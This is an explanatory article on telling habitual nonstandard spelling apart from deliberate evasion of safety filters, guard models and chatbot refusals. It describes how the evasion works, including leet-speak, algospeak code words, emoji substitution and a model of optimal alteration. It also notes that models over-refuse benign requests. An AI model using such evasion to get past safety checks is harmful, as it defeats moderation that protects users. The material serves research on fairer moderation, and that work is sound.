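# Telling habitual nonstandard writing apart from deliberate filter evasion

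## How do safety filters read text, and why does spelling matter to them?

A safety filter is software that checks text and determines what happens to it. Social media companies run filters on posts, comments and messages. Chatbot companies run them on what users type and what the chatbot writes back. These chatbots are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue and answer text.

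Much of the text these filters check is nonstandard, meaning that its spelling, script, wording or symbols differ from what schools teach. People write Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters, spell words the way they say them, make typos, and use slang and emoji. Usually this is habitual writing, which is how people write when they aren't thinking about a filter. But some people engage in filter evasion, changing the form of a message so that an automated system misses a meaning that readers still understand. The two can look identical. A "1" in place of an "i" could be a joke, a habit from gaming chat or an attempt to get an insult past a filter. How much the "1" affects a filter depends on the kind of filter.

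### Word lists

The simplest filter searches a string of characters for matches to a list of banned words and phrases. When it finds one, it typically masks the word with asterisks or hash marks, hides the message or refuses to post it. Instagram's Hidden Words feature, for instance, lets users add their own words, phrases and emoji to the list, and moves offensive replies from strangers into a separate folder.

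Changing one character is enough to break a match, and so is inserting a soft hyphen, a mark that most software never displays. Operators respond by adding variants. Meta, for example, announced in *Updates to How We Protect People on Instagram From Abuse* (2022) that it had improved Hidden Words to catch a "1" used in place of an "i". Operators can also loosen the matching, for example by ignoring spaces and punctuation, but looser matching also flags innocent text. A filter that bans the word "ass" can turn "classical" into "cl\*\*\*ical", and if it ignores spaces it will also blank out part of "as suspected". Early spam and swear filters often blocked the name of the English town of Penistone.

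### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive or offensive a text looks. People label thousands of comments, and the model learns which features of the text go with which label. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It runs until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

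*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a service that takes in a sentence or short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Perspective has no information about who is writing, to whom, or what came before, so an insult between old friends gets the same score as one between enemies. It also scores only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such comments on a real website are toxic.

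A filter acts on a text only when the text's score passes a threshold, which someone has to choose. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers tended to choose a threshold separately for each study, often without reporting it. On a large platform, choosing the action is a separate step. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and another system that then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to human reviewers. Meta also demotes some posts that do not qualify for removal, according to its *Taking action*. Writers may never learn that Meta has demoted their posts.

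### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests to another model, or that model's answers, as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one built at Meta. The guard takes in a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the chatbot's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", plus the category if unsafe. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard labels the question safe and the answer unsafe. Developers can use the probability the guard assigns to its first word as a score, so they can set a threshold here too.

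*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the written policy and has to infer the rules from labeled examples. OpenAI's guard models read the policy directly, so a developer can change it without retraining them. They are slower and cost more to run, though, and OpenAI reported that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform them.

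So companies screen messages with cheap systems before using expensive ones. The gaming platform Roblox combines fixed rules, small specialized models, and very large models that check only the messages the small ones cannot classify confidently. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) credits this combination with better detection of leet-speak, in which numbers or symbols replace letters. But if a small model confidently passes a misspelled threat, the large model never checks it.

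When a guard or classifier flags a chatbot conversation, the user may get a warning or no answer. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes both responses, along with account bans in rare, egregious cases. Anthropic's biology classifiers instead pass a blocked request to a less capable model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

### A model's own trained refusals

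Developers also train chatbots to decline some requests themselves, without a separate filter. The chatbot processes the whole conversation, and its refusal serves as the equivalent of a filter's flag.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. The paper calls this method brittle when intent is unclear. For example, a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework could come from a student or from someone building a bomb. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, so they focus more on the answer and rely less on guesses about the user. This should help people with unusual spelling, since a model that guesses at intent might treat their spelling as a sign of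 bad intent, though the firework example doesn't test the effect of spelling.

A harmful-looking request is also a poor predictor of a harmful response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the models. A filter that rejects every suspicious prompt would therefore mostly block prompts that would have received safe responses. The prompts were single questions from public datasets, so the figures may not apply to ordinary traffic or long conversations.

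A message may pass through several of these systems. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists blocklists, classifiers, reasoning models and human review. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, the company is moving toward more advanced AI that it expects to interpret slang, emoji meanings and regional code words, but people will still make the final decision on matters such as appeals against disabled accounts.

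### What a changed spelling does to a model

Language models, including guard models, generally process text as tokens rather than raw letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up what it learned about the token in training. The vocabulary is mostly based on frequency, so common strings get their own token and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into pieces.

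Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give a harmless example. These are the pieces that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o produces:

| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| doctor | doctor |
| doctro | doct + ro |

A human reader barely notices the misspelling of "doctor". The model, however, no longer receives the single token that appeared in countless training sentences about medicine, and must infer the meaning from two less familiar pieces and the words around them. A spelling's rarity matters much more here than its correctness. A tokenizer whose training text contained "teh" often enough may well have a single token for it. Similarly, a nonstandard spelling that millions of people use online should cause a model less trouble than one from a small community.

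A misspelling can split a word into pieces that include a rude word as well as a rare fragment. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly" with an extra "s", which can split into "ass" and "sembly", a piece so rare that some models have learned hardly anything about it. The effect can be small, as misspellings of this sort lowered accuracy by only 1.78% and 0.98% in the two Qwen-3 models tested.

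The effect of altered spelling on a language model can also be large. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, then asked them easy questions in clean and altered spellings. The models lost 15% of their accuracy on average with English typos, and 53% with either Chinese written in Latin letters without spaces or English in decorative Unicode lettering. These models were small by current standards, and larger models are less affected, at least by typos. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, added one stray character to an important word in questions that each model had answered correctly. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 still got 86% of them right, and the largest got 95%.

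None of these experiments tested a safety filter. They make it plausible that altered spelling leaves a filter with weaker evidence about meaning, but they don't show which mistake will follow. The filter might miss a threat it would have caught in standard spelling, or it might flag a harmless message if the odd pieces resemble ones that appeared mostly in abusive text in its training data.

### Counting the mistakes

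A false positive is harmless text that a system flags. A miss is harmful text that it passes. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. If the operator raised the threshold so that only 60 harmful and 10 harmless messages were flagged, precision would rise to 86%, but the number of harmful messages the filter missed would double from 20 to 40. Precision falls as harmful messages become rarer, even if the filter doesn't change.

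AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for all users together can look excellent even when the filter ranks one small group's harmless messages far too high, so it helps to know whose messages were included.

Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. Meta warns that overly aggressive technology would remove millions of posts that break no rule, while overly cautious technology would fail to recognize a lightly edited copy of a banned image. Some developers accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic says its biology classifier blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. It chose a wider margin for its later Fable 5.1 model because that model is better at hacking, and it defined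 false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Read literally, that definition excludes benign requests inside the margin. The definition used here includes them, as would probably anyone whose harmless question was blocked.

A model trained to refuse harmful prompts can also produce false positives by refusing benign ones. Anthropic calls this over-refusal in its reporting on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

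### Harm and evasion are separate questions

All of these measures concern harm. Whether a writer was dodging a filter is a different matter, and putting the two together gives four cases:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Someone greets a friend with "7abibi", Arabic for "my dear" in Latin letters and numerals | Someone threatens a neighbor in the dialect spelling they use every day |
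| Evasive | Someone grieving writes "unalive" for suicide, fearing that a filter will hide the post | A dealer swaps letters in a drug's name so that the advertisement stays up |

"Unalive" is algospeak, a coded word that people adopt to avoid real or imagined automated moderation. The grieving writer is evading a filter but doing no harm, so a system that treated strange spelling as evidence of harm would misjudge them. The person threatening a neighbor is dangerous but isn't thinking about filters, and a system that excused all habitual spelling would let that threat through.

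A filter can often work without knowing why a writer spelled a word a certain way. Roblox gives the example of a player who types "There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" to warn a friend. The player may write "fkng" because everyone in the chat does, or because the full word gets blocked. Roblox's rules forbid swearing in either case, and its software can rephrase the message without determining which reason applies.

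The reason for a nonstandard spelling matters when an operator punishes evasion as a separate offense, as some forums do, or when a system counts odd spelling as a warning sign about the person. Moderation then requires judging the writer's intent, which is hard because "fkng" looks the same whether it was typed out of habit or to evade a filter.

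## Why do people write in nonstandard ways when no filter is involved?

### Arabic in Latin letters and numerals

Early mobile phones handled the Arabic script badly, so people texted in Arabic using Latin letters and numerals. Phones now come with Arabic keyboards, but many people still write this way and call it Arabizi, Arabish or Franco. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers about it between June and August 2025 (*Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, 2026).

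Ninety-one respondents left comments, and the most common reason they gave for using Arabizi was speed, which 13 people mentioned. Eleven found it easier when mixing languages because they didn't have to switch keyboards, and ten thought it suited informal texting. Eight pointed out that some people, such as Arabs raised abroad, can't read Arabic script. But 15 people worried about losing their Arabic or their cultural identity, and three said they were used to Arabizi and felt guilty about it. None of the eight themes the researchers found in the comments involved avoiding moderation, although the survey didn't ask about that.

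Opinions and habits varied by country. In Egypt, 22 of 33 respondents thought Arabizi was useful only in very limited contexts, and ten had stopped using it. In Algeria, 13 of 21 gave the same answer, but hardly any had stopped. In Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia, some respondents saw little use for Arabizi, others preferred it to Arabic script, and eight across the three countries typed Arabic only in Arabizi.

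These numbers describe only the survey's respondents, not whole countries. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which a survey spreads from one contact to the next, and they started from social media, personal networks and research mailing lists. Researchers, students and people between about 24 and 44 are therefore probably overrepresented. Keleg and colleagues cite a 2024 thesis by Muhammad Wafa that found Arabizi was widely used among Egyptians aged 17 to 23, so the decline in Egypt may partly reflect who answered the survey.

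The numerals represent sounds that English and French lack. Writers chose some of them for their shape. The "3" looks like a mirror image of ع, a consonant made deep in the throat, and the "7" looks a little like ح, a strongly breathed "h". The "7" in "7abibi" is therefore ordinary spelling, unlike a "1" in place of an "i", which replaces a letter the Latin alphabet already has. Software that decoded the "7" as leet-speak for "t" would produce "tabibi", which is Arabic for "my doctor".

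Keleg and colleagues also asked people to spell common words from their own dialects, 210 words in all. Each word drew about 21 answers but only a handful of different spellings, from an average of 3.8 per word in Lebanon to 6.6 in Algeria. Often one spelling was the clear favorite. For the word meaning "old", 18 of 29 Tunisian answers were "9dim", while 9 of 14 Lebanese answers were "adim". The most common choices for four Arabic letters show both the agreement within each country and the differences between them:

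| Arabic letter | Algeria | Egypt | Lebanon | Morocco | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ح (strongly breathed "h") | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| خ (as in Scottish "loch") | kh | 5 | kh | kh | 5 |
| ش ("sh") | ch | sh | sh | ch | ch |
| ق (a "k" made far back in the mouth) | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Some differences come from pronunciation. Many Egyptians and Lebanese pronounce ق as the catch in the middle of "uh-oh", which Arabizi writers spell "2". Others come from schooling, such as "ch" for "sh", which is a French spelling. Some preferences are weak, however. Tunisians used "5" 29 times and "kh" 28 times.

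Readers can often recognize these patterns. Ten people, two from each country, judged Arabizi versions of 189 sentences that contained no telltale local words. The Egyptian, Lebanese and Moroccan judges recognized more than 90% of the versions from their own country. The Algerian judges did worse with their neighbors' spelling and mistook most Moroccan versions for Algerian. The judges had written the versions themselves, so each saw some of their own work, which probably raised the scores.

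### Romanized and mixed Hindi and Bangla

Hundreds of millions of Indians use romanization, which means writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script, according to *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026). Some of the best evidence that the habit has nothing to do with concealment comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian nonprofit that advises on pregnancy and newborn care. People asking whether a symptom is dangerous have every reason to want to be understood, and 702 of the 860 Hindi messages were in Latin letters, as were 383 of the 523 in Telugu, a language of southern India.

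Keyboards are part of the explanation. To design a Hindi keyboard, Google's developers had to fit 12 vowels and 36 consonants into about 40 characters, according to Google's *An easier way to type in Hindi and 10 other Indian languages*. *Sentiment Analysis on Bangla and Romanized Bangla Text* (2016) attributes the popularity of romanized Bangla to the ease of typing it on any standard keyboard, and adds that it appears even in government-sanctioned announcements. But keyboards can't explain everything. Marathi uses the same script as Hindi, yet only 165 of the 418 Marathi messages in the WhatsApp sample were romanized. Urdu fits a keyboard fairly easily, but people still widely romanize it.

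Romanization is also much older than phones. Brandt writes in *Why Dots and Dashes Matter* that colonial scholars sometimes preferred Roman letters even for languages that had their own scripts, and in 1787 William Jones published a treatise on how to spell Asian words in Roman letters.

These languages have no common standard for romanization, so people spell roughly by ear. Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020), in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, mention a single comment thread in which the Hindi word for "corruption" appeared as "bhrastachar", "bhrashtachar", "barashtachaar" and "bharastachar". They also asked native speakers to spell words and then give any alternatives they could think of. The speakers gave an average of 1.8 spellings per Hindi word, 3.8 per Bengali word and 4.2 per Urdu word.

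The variation has limits. The four spellings of "corruption" differ in their vowels and in where they put an "h", but the other consonants come in almost the same order. Romanized spelling can also follow pronunciation rather than the original script. Hindi has a mark for a nasal sound that people romanize as "m" in "sampurn", because the lips close for the following "p", and as "n" in "sanskrit", because they don't close for the "s".

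Many writers also code-mix, using two or more languages in one message. *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text* (2016) gives the example "sir hlp plzz naa", where the English words are shortened or stretched and "naa" is a Hindi particle that softens the request. Mixing can have its own grammar. In *The Syntax of Codeswitching in the Bangla Verbal Domain*, Rahman studied the speech of eight young people in Dhaka and found that they combined an English verb with the Bangla "kora" ("to do") and another Bangla verb, a construction that belongs to neither language on its own. The sample is small, but the pattern would be hard to explain as careless English.

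### Spellings that record speech

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that not all Black Americans speak it and that some of its speakers aren't Black. The paper's examples from Twitter include "den" for "then", which reflects pronunciation, and "he woke" for "he is woke", which follows a grammatical rule for leaving out "is".

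Eisenstein (2013), in *Phonological Factors in Social Media Writing*, tested how closely nonstandard spellings on Twitter follow speech. English speakers are more likely to drop the "t" from "left" before a consonant, as in "left the house", than before a vowel, as in "left a tip". On Twitter, the next word began with a vowel 19% of the time after "lef" and 35% of the time after "left". These rates should have been about equal if users had simply picked up "lef" as a new written word. The gap was much smaller for "jus" and "just", at 9% and 11%.

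Some of this could come from set phrases, so Eisenstein also controlled for which word came next. With that control, people were less likely to write "lef", "jus" and "wit" ("with") before a vowel, although in the raw counts "wit" came before a vowel slightly more often than "with" did. The effect was not significant for "kno", which served as a comparison because it sounds the same as "know". People seem to follow a rule of pronunciation when they type, very likely without noticing.

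The spellings also vary by place and social group. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) took 31 respellings that earlier research had linked to African American English (AAE) pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure" and "iont" for "I don't". A statistical model of Twitter language associated 30 of them with AAE. *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media* (Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) compared 25 pairs such as "skreet" and "street" in 79,396 tweets and found the AAE forms more often in the states along the Gulf of Mexico. But the correlations were weak. The best predictors, including the share of Black residents in the nearest city, explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation.

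AAE varies by region. The linguist Taylor Jones used more than 30 nonstandard spellings on Twitter to map AAE dialect regions, which don't match those of other American English (abstract reproduced in Zwicky's *Variation in AAVE*, 2015). Language Jones' *A different look at AAE dialect regions* (2018) reports that the South-to-North pattern for "sholl" turned up again in another million tweets. *The Social Dynamics of Language Change in Online Networks* (2016) lists more local forms: "yeen" ("you ain't") for Atlanta, "ard" ("alright") for Baltimore and "asl" ("as hell") for Chicago. A reader from elsewhere could easily mistake "asl" for the old chat-room question about age, sex and location.

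Speaking a dialect isn't enough to make someone write it. Eisenstein describes a 2004 study of 50 third-graders who spoke African American English (AAE) but used only a third as many AAE features in writing as in speech. The study attributed this to how seldom they had seen AAE in print. Social media and texting have since supplied plenty of written examples. Some examples in Scotland are official. Tatman (2015) reports in *#go awn* that people there write "dae" for "do", a spelling that the national education agency also uses in teaching materials.

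### Language learners and dyslexic writers

Language learners usually misspell words while trying to use the standard spelling. They often spell words as they hear them, and their first language affects what they hear. Arabic has no "p", for example, so an Arabic speaker may write "broblem" for "problem". English is harder to spell by ear because its spelling is a poor guide to its sound. When Roark and colleagues asked Tamil speakers to write the borrowed word "temple" in Latin letters, most answers used the English spelling, but one was "tempil".

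Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling words. Some dyslexic errors follow the sound of a word, such as "sed" for "said", while others drop, double or reorder letters. A dyslexic writer may spell one word two ways in the same message, so any particular misspelling is less likely to recur than "wit" or "7abibi". But the difficulty persists from message to message and affects harmless words as well as sensitive ones.

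### Abbreviations, lengthened words, slang and emoji

*Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) traces many abbreviations to the strict size limit that text messages once had. *Through the Twitter Glass* (2020) observes that people also respell words simply to vary from the norm, as in "monthz", which is no shorter than "months". Writers do this expecting readers to understand them. The same paper quotes a tweet about getting "nails done today b4 9", in which the "4" represents a sound and the "9" is a number.

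People may also use casual spellings to be friendly. In a 2003 study of text messages, described in Tatman's review of earlier research, Thurlow and Brown argued that nonstandard spellings create a relaxed, speech-like style that helps people stay close. Young people aren't the only ones who write this way, but age can matter. A 2006 study of Swiss-German chat rooms, also in Tatman's review, found that younger users wrote more dialect.

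Lengthened words and emoji add some of the tone that writing otherwise lacks. Roy, Sharif and Islam (2026), in *BanglishDepYT*, collected 191,000 Bengali comments on YouTube videos related to mental health and kept 163,217 after filtering for quality. Of these, 16.6% contained lengthened words, 22.4% contained emoticons or similar symbols, and 7.9% contained romanized words. Stretching a word can signal how strongly someone feels, which matters in comments where people describe being lonely or depressed. Writers may even choose which letter to repeat based on speech. Lamontagne and McCulloch, in *Phonological variation on Twitter*, use repeated letters in three French dialects to argue that writers act on their intuitions about sound.

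Slang and emoji depend more on shared knowledge. Someone who replies to a joke with a skull emoji usually means that they are "dead" from laughing, and "lls" is a Baltimore way of saying that something is funny. An outsider may be unable to work out either meaning from the symbols alone.

### What habitual spellings have in common

People who use nonstandard spellings out of habit tend to do so throughout a message. Tatman collected 45 tweets containing a Scottish spelling such as "tae" for "to", and 84% contained more than one variant spelling, with an average of three per tweet. Among 74 tweets with an American spelling such as "awn" for "on", half contained at least one other variant. The Hindi speaker who asked the health nonprofit "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" (what should and shouldn't one do in the eighth month?) shortened ordinary words such as "do" and "not", which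 there is no reason to filter.

The spellings also recur in one person's writing. Tatman examined the latest 100 tweets of a Scottish football fan, chosen because he often used such spellings, and found that 64 contained at least one. He used them in 21 of 25 tweets about sports and in 10 of 11 insulting replies, but in only 3 of 13 replies that weren't insulting. This is a small sample from one man, but he may simply write more Scots when he's annoyed, so unusual spelling in a hostile message isn't necessarily evasion.

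Most habitual forms are also known to a community, which is why the Egyptian judges could recognize Egyptian Arabizi and people in Baltimore can read "ard". Errors by learners and dyslexic writers are a partial exception, because these writers may make similar mistakes without having agreed on the spelling or learned it from friends.

Random typos fit none of these patterns. Keleg and colleagues discarded 248 of their 4,718 Arabizi spellings, about 5%, because they contained typos. A typo such as "doctro" can occur in any word, including a sensitive one, and may never recur. A deliberate nonstandard spelling can also be limited to one word or phrase. Some people write "awf" only in "go awf", a set phrase of approval, and someone writing in standard English may include a single "7abibi".

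People also use spellings that aren't their own. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 20 uses of "bafroom" on Twitter came from people quoting or discussing the pronunciation. One of them was repeating a text message from a five-year-old sister.

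## When does an altered spelling count as evasion?

Filter evasion depends on the writer's purpose, so no list of suspicious spellings can define it. Someone who writes "s3x" to get past a filter is evading it even if the filter catches the post. A message can also get past a filter without evasion, as when the filter misses a threat written in the writer's usual dialect spelling.

Two people can make the same change for different purposes. Someone who puts asterisks in a swear word because a filter might hide the post is evading the filter, but someone who does it to spare readers' feelings is not. A journalist who writes "seggs" (algospeak for "sex") in an article about online slang is quoting the word, much as people on Twitter quoted "bafroom". People who drop a sensitive topic altogether are censoring themselves rather than evading a filter, because they write nothing about it for readers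 to understand.

An altered spelling is harder to classify when the writer has mixed motives. A Roblox player who types "fkng" may be both following the chat's habits and avoiding a block. One test is whether the writer would have spelled the word normally if there were no filter. Usually only the writer could answer that, and someone who has typed "fkng" for years may not know.

### Who should understand, and who shouldn't

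Cho and Kim (2021), in *Google-trickers, Yaminjeongeum, and Leetspeak*, sorted deliberately altered Korean writing by asking whether there is an audience that should understand it, and whether there is a person or system that shouldn't. The answers give four types:

| | Someone or something to keep out | Nobody to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| An audience to reach | Tricks | Memes |
| No audience to reach | Fillers | Codes |

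One example of a trick comes from the rental site Airbnb. A Korean guest wants to warn other Koreans that a room is dirty without offending the foreign host, who will read the review through machine translation. The guest puts the English words "the love" into a Korean sentence, where they sound like part of the Korean for "it's dirty". Korean readers understand the complaint, but the translated review looks like praise to the host.

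Like other memes, "noin koraebang" is a joke for people who will get it, and its altered spelling isn't meant to hide anything from anyone. It swaps two sounds in "koin noraebang", or coin karaoke, so that the phrase begins with the Korean word for an elderly person.

Fillers are closer to exclamations. For example, typing a common Korean swear word with the keyboard set to English produces "tlqkf". People use such forms in game chats to vent without triggering the filter, not to tell anyone anything in particular. Codes, such as a private cipher in a diary, are meant only for the writer. Cho and Kim left codes out of their detailed analysis because people seldom make them with ordinary wordplay.

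Memes and codes are not filter evasion, but most fillers are. Tricks can be either. Spammers use them when they slip numbers into an advertisement to get past a spam detector, and so does the Airbnb guest who fools a translation program out of tact. The guest's review fits the wording of the definition, since an automated system misses a meaning that readers get, but it evades no filter and gives a moderator nothing to act on.

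The types depend on what the writer had in mind, and Cho and Kim acknowledge that it can be unclear whether an audience or an outsider is present. They believe tricks, memes and fillers are all common online, but acknowledge that they have no counts, as they hadn't yet labeled a collection of real messages. Their work can't be used to estimate what share of altered spellings are jokes, or how often two people sorting the same messages would agree.

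### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines algospeak as communication in which people deliberately change the surface of a message, including its spelling, wording, grammar or symbols, so that fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it but their audience can still understand it. These aims conflict because changes that confuse a filter can also confuse readers.

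The paper turns this into a model. Let *d* be the amount of alteration, *U* the share of readers who still understand the message, and *D* the chance that a filter flags it. Both *U* and *D* fall as *d* rises. For *U*, the model uses an S-shaped curve:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(α(*d* − β)))

Here β is the amount of alteration at which only half of the readers still understand, and α controls how steeply understanding falls around that point. Readers who share a lot of background with the writer can cope with more alteration, so their β is higher. The writer's best choice is the *d* that maximizes *U* × (1 − *D*), which is roughly the share of readers who would understand the message multiplied by its chance of getting through. Some invented numbers show why a moderate amount of alteration can work best:

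| Words altered | Readers who understand (*U*) | Chance of a flag (*D*) | *U* × (1 − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 3 in 10 | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| 5 in 10 | 30% | 10% | 27% |

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one by seven methods, to five degrees each, producing 700 messages. For example, they replaced up to five words with emoji in a sentence claiming that masks starve the brain of oxygen. They then had seven language models classify each message as misinformation or not and, in a separate test, try to restore the original words.

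Writers of algospeak want to get past a filter and still be understood, but neither of the two methods tested achieved both with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Replacing the four most important words with code words got 80% of the sentences past the model, but the model could restore a single code word only 40% of the time, so code words may have hidden the meaning too well. When words were respelled, for example with a "3" for an "e", the model could restore most of them, but it still caught more than 80% of the sentences at the highest level of alteration.

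However, no people took part, and language models served as both the readers and the filter. A model's failure to decode a word is weak evidence that teenagers who see it every day would fail too. People do misread algospeak, though. The actress Julia Fox left an apparently unsympathetic comment on a TikTok post about "mascara" without knowing that the word stood for sexual abuse, and later apologized.

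The definition of algospeak applies to anyone who wants to reach readers without alerting a filter. The model's assumptions are narrower, since the writer is a "malicious actor" who wants a harmful message to reach as many people as possible. But the formula does not depend on malice, and a nurse who makes videos about contraception faces the same trade-off.

### Evading a filter without meaning harm

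Many people who evade filters say they are trying to discuss something legitimate. In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) found through interviews that creators used algospeak for harmless subjects that TikTok seemed not to want. For example, creators write "SA" for sexual assault and "seggs" in sex education videos. They hoped to avoid unfair penalties, including shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly limits who sees a post. Algospeak helped them avoid penalties but often made it harder to produce good videos.

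These accounts come from the creators themselves, who have reason to describe their posts as harmless and their penalties as unfair. But news organizations openly alter spellings too. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, uses symbols, numbers and asterisks in its TikTok posts, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. Erika Marzano, who manages audience development there, said that TikTok sometimes flagged videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team avoids euphemisms because many make sense only in one language, culture or group. The model's trade-off applies here, because a broadcaster that works in 32 languages can't assume that its viewers share much slang.

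People also disguise words to avoid political censorship. Cho and Kim describe Chinese internet users who combined the words for "rice" and "bunny", pronounced "mi" and "tu", to get posts about the #MeToo movement past censors. These posts are evasive by any reasonable definition, but the censors and the women who wrote about being harassed would disagree about whether they are harmful.

Evasion shows that a writer expected a filter to block their post, but not that the post deserved to be blocked. The writer may have seen the filter remove harmless posts. Even a harmful message doesn't prove that its writer meant harm, since someone who disguises a false claim about masks may believe it and think they are helping.

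### Filters that may not exist

People also alter words to get past filters that may not be there. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels. Of these channels, 73 also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao looked for captions in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters for no linguistic reason, as when the second character in the word for "elf" became an "L". About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained such changes. Altered words are probably more common than this, because Zhao didn't count emoji, split words or euphemisms.

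The narration is a rough guide to what these creators would have written without a filter. They altered the captions but left the audio alone, so viewers could hear the ordinary word while reading the disguised one. Habit is therefore unlikely to explain the first use of each altered spelling, though later users may have copied it.

Creators were most likely to alter words about killing, which they changed in 5.5% of appearances, but they also disguised words such as "first" and "most". China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin enforces this against sellers. Liang Li, a Douyin vice president, said the restriction didn't apply to ordinary users. He also said it was "just rumors" that people must write "mi" ("rice") instead of "money".

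Many creators evidently don't trust such assurances, and they might be right not to. Zhao couldn't establish whether any platform actually suppressed the words. In a sample containing 171 altered words, two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky language together flagged only 61 of the originals. Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation matter more here than what platforms actually moderate.

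The creators seemed to respond somewhat to actual rules. In videos with a paid advertisement, they altered superlatives in 3.0% of cases, compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted that day. But they altered words about the police less often in the videos with advertisements (1.3% compared with 3.3%). Only 498 videos had these advertisements, and Zhao has no firm explanation for the drop.

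By the definition used here, disguising "first" in a film summary is evasion even if no filter would have reacted to the word, because the creator's purpose is the same either way. But the summary may contain nothing that anyone would want to remove, so a system that treated stray Latin letters as a sign of forbidden content would flag harmless film summaries.

### When a disguise becomes an ordinary word

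People were disguising words online long before the term "algospeak" appeared around 2021. Chinese internet users had spent decades developing euphemisms to get around censorship. *The Washington Post* brought the term to a wide audience in 2022. In a poll *Forbes* reported that year, nearly a third of American social media users said they used emoji or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

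People may keep using a substitute word where there is no filter to evade. For example, a creator writes "unalive" because a filter might react to "kill" or "suicide". Viewers copy the word, some because they share the worry and others because it's what people say in such videos. Eventually a teenager says "unalive" aloud to a friend at school. The teenager is using slang and isn't evading anything, although the word would appear on any list of algospeak.

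Nobody seems to have counted how many people who write "unalive" are still trying to avoid a filter, and the number can't be inferred from the word's spread alone. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store* describes how a workaround for content creators has begun to change journalism, but a newsroom may still use algospeak to avoid filters, as Deutsche Welle does.

An altered word on a platform that wouldn't block it is better evidence of habit, but it can also mislead. The Chinese creators' captions were part of the video image, so anyone who uploaded the same file to Douyin and YouTube showed the disguised words on both. An "L" on YouTube may therefore reflect fear of being blocked on Douyin rather than habit. Zhao points out that when people post one version everywhere, the strictest platform has the most influence over how they write.

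Once a substitute is well known, an operator can add it to a word list. The people who coined it may switch to another, while those who use it as an ordinary word keep writing it and start getting flagged.

### Hashtags in eating-disorder communities

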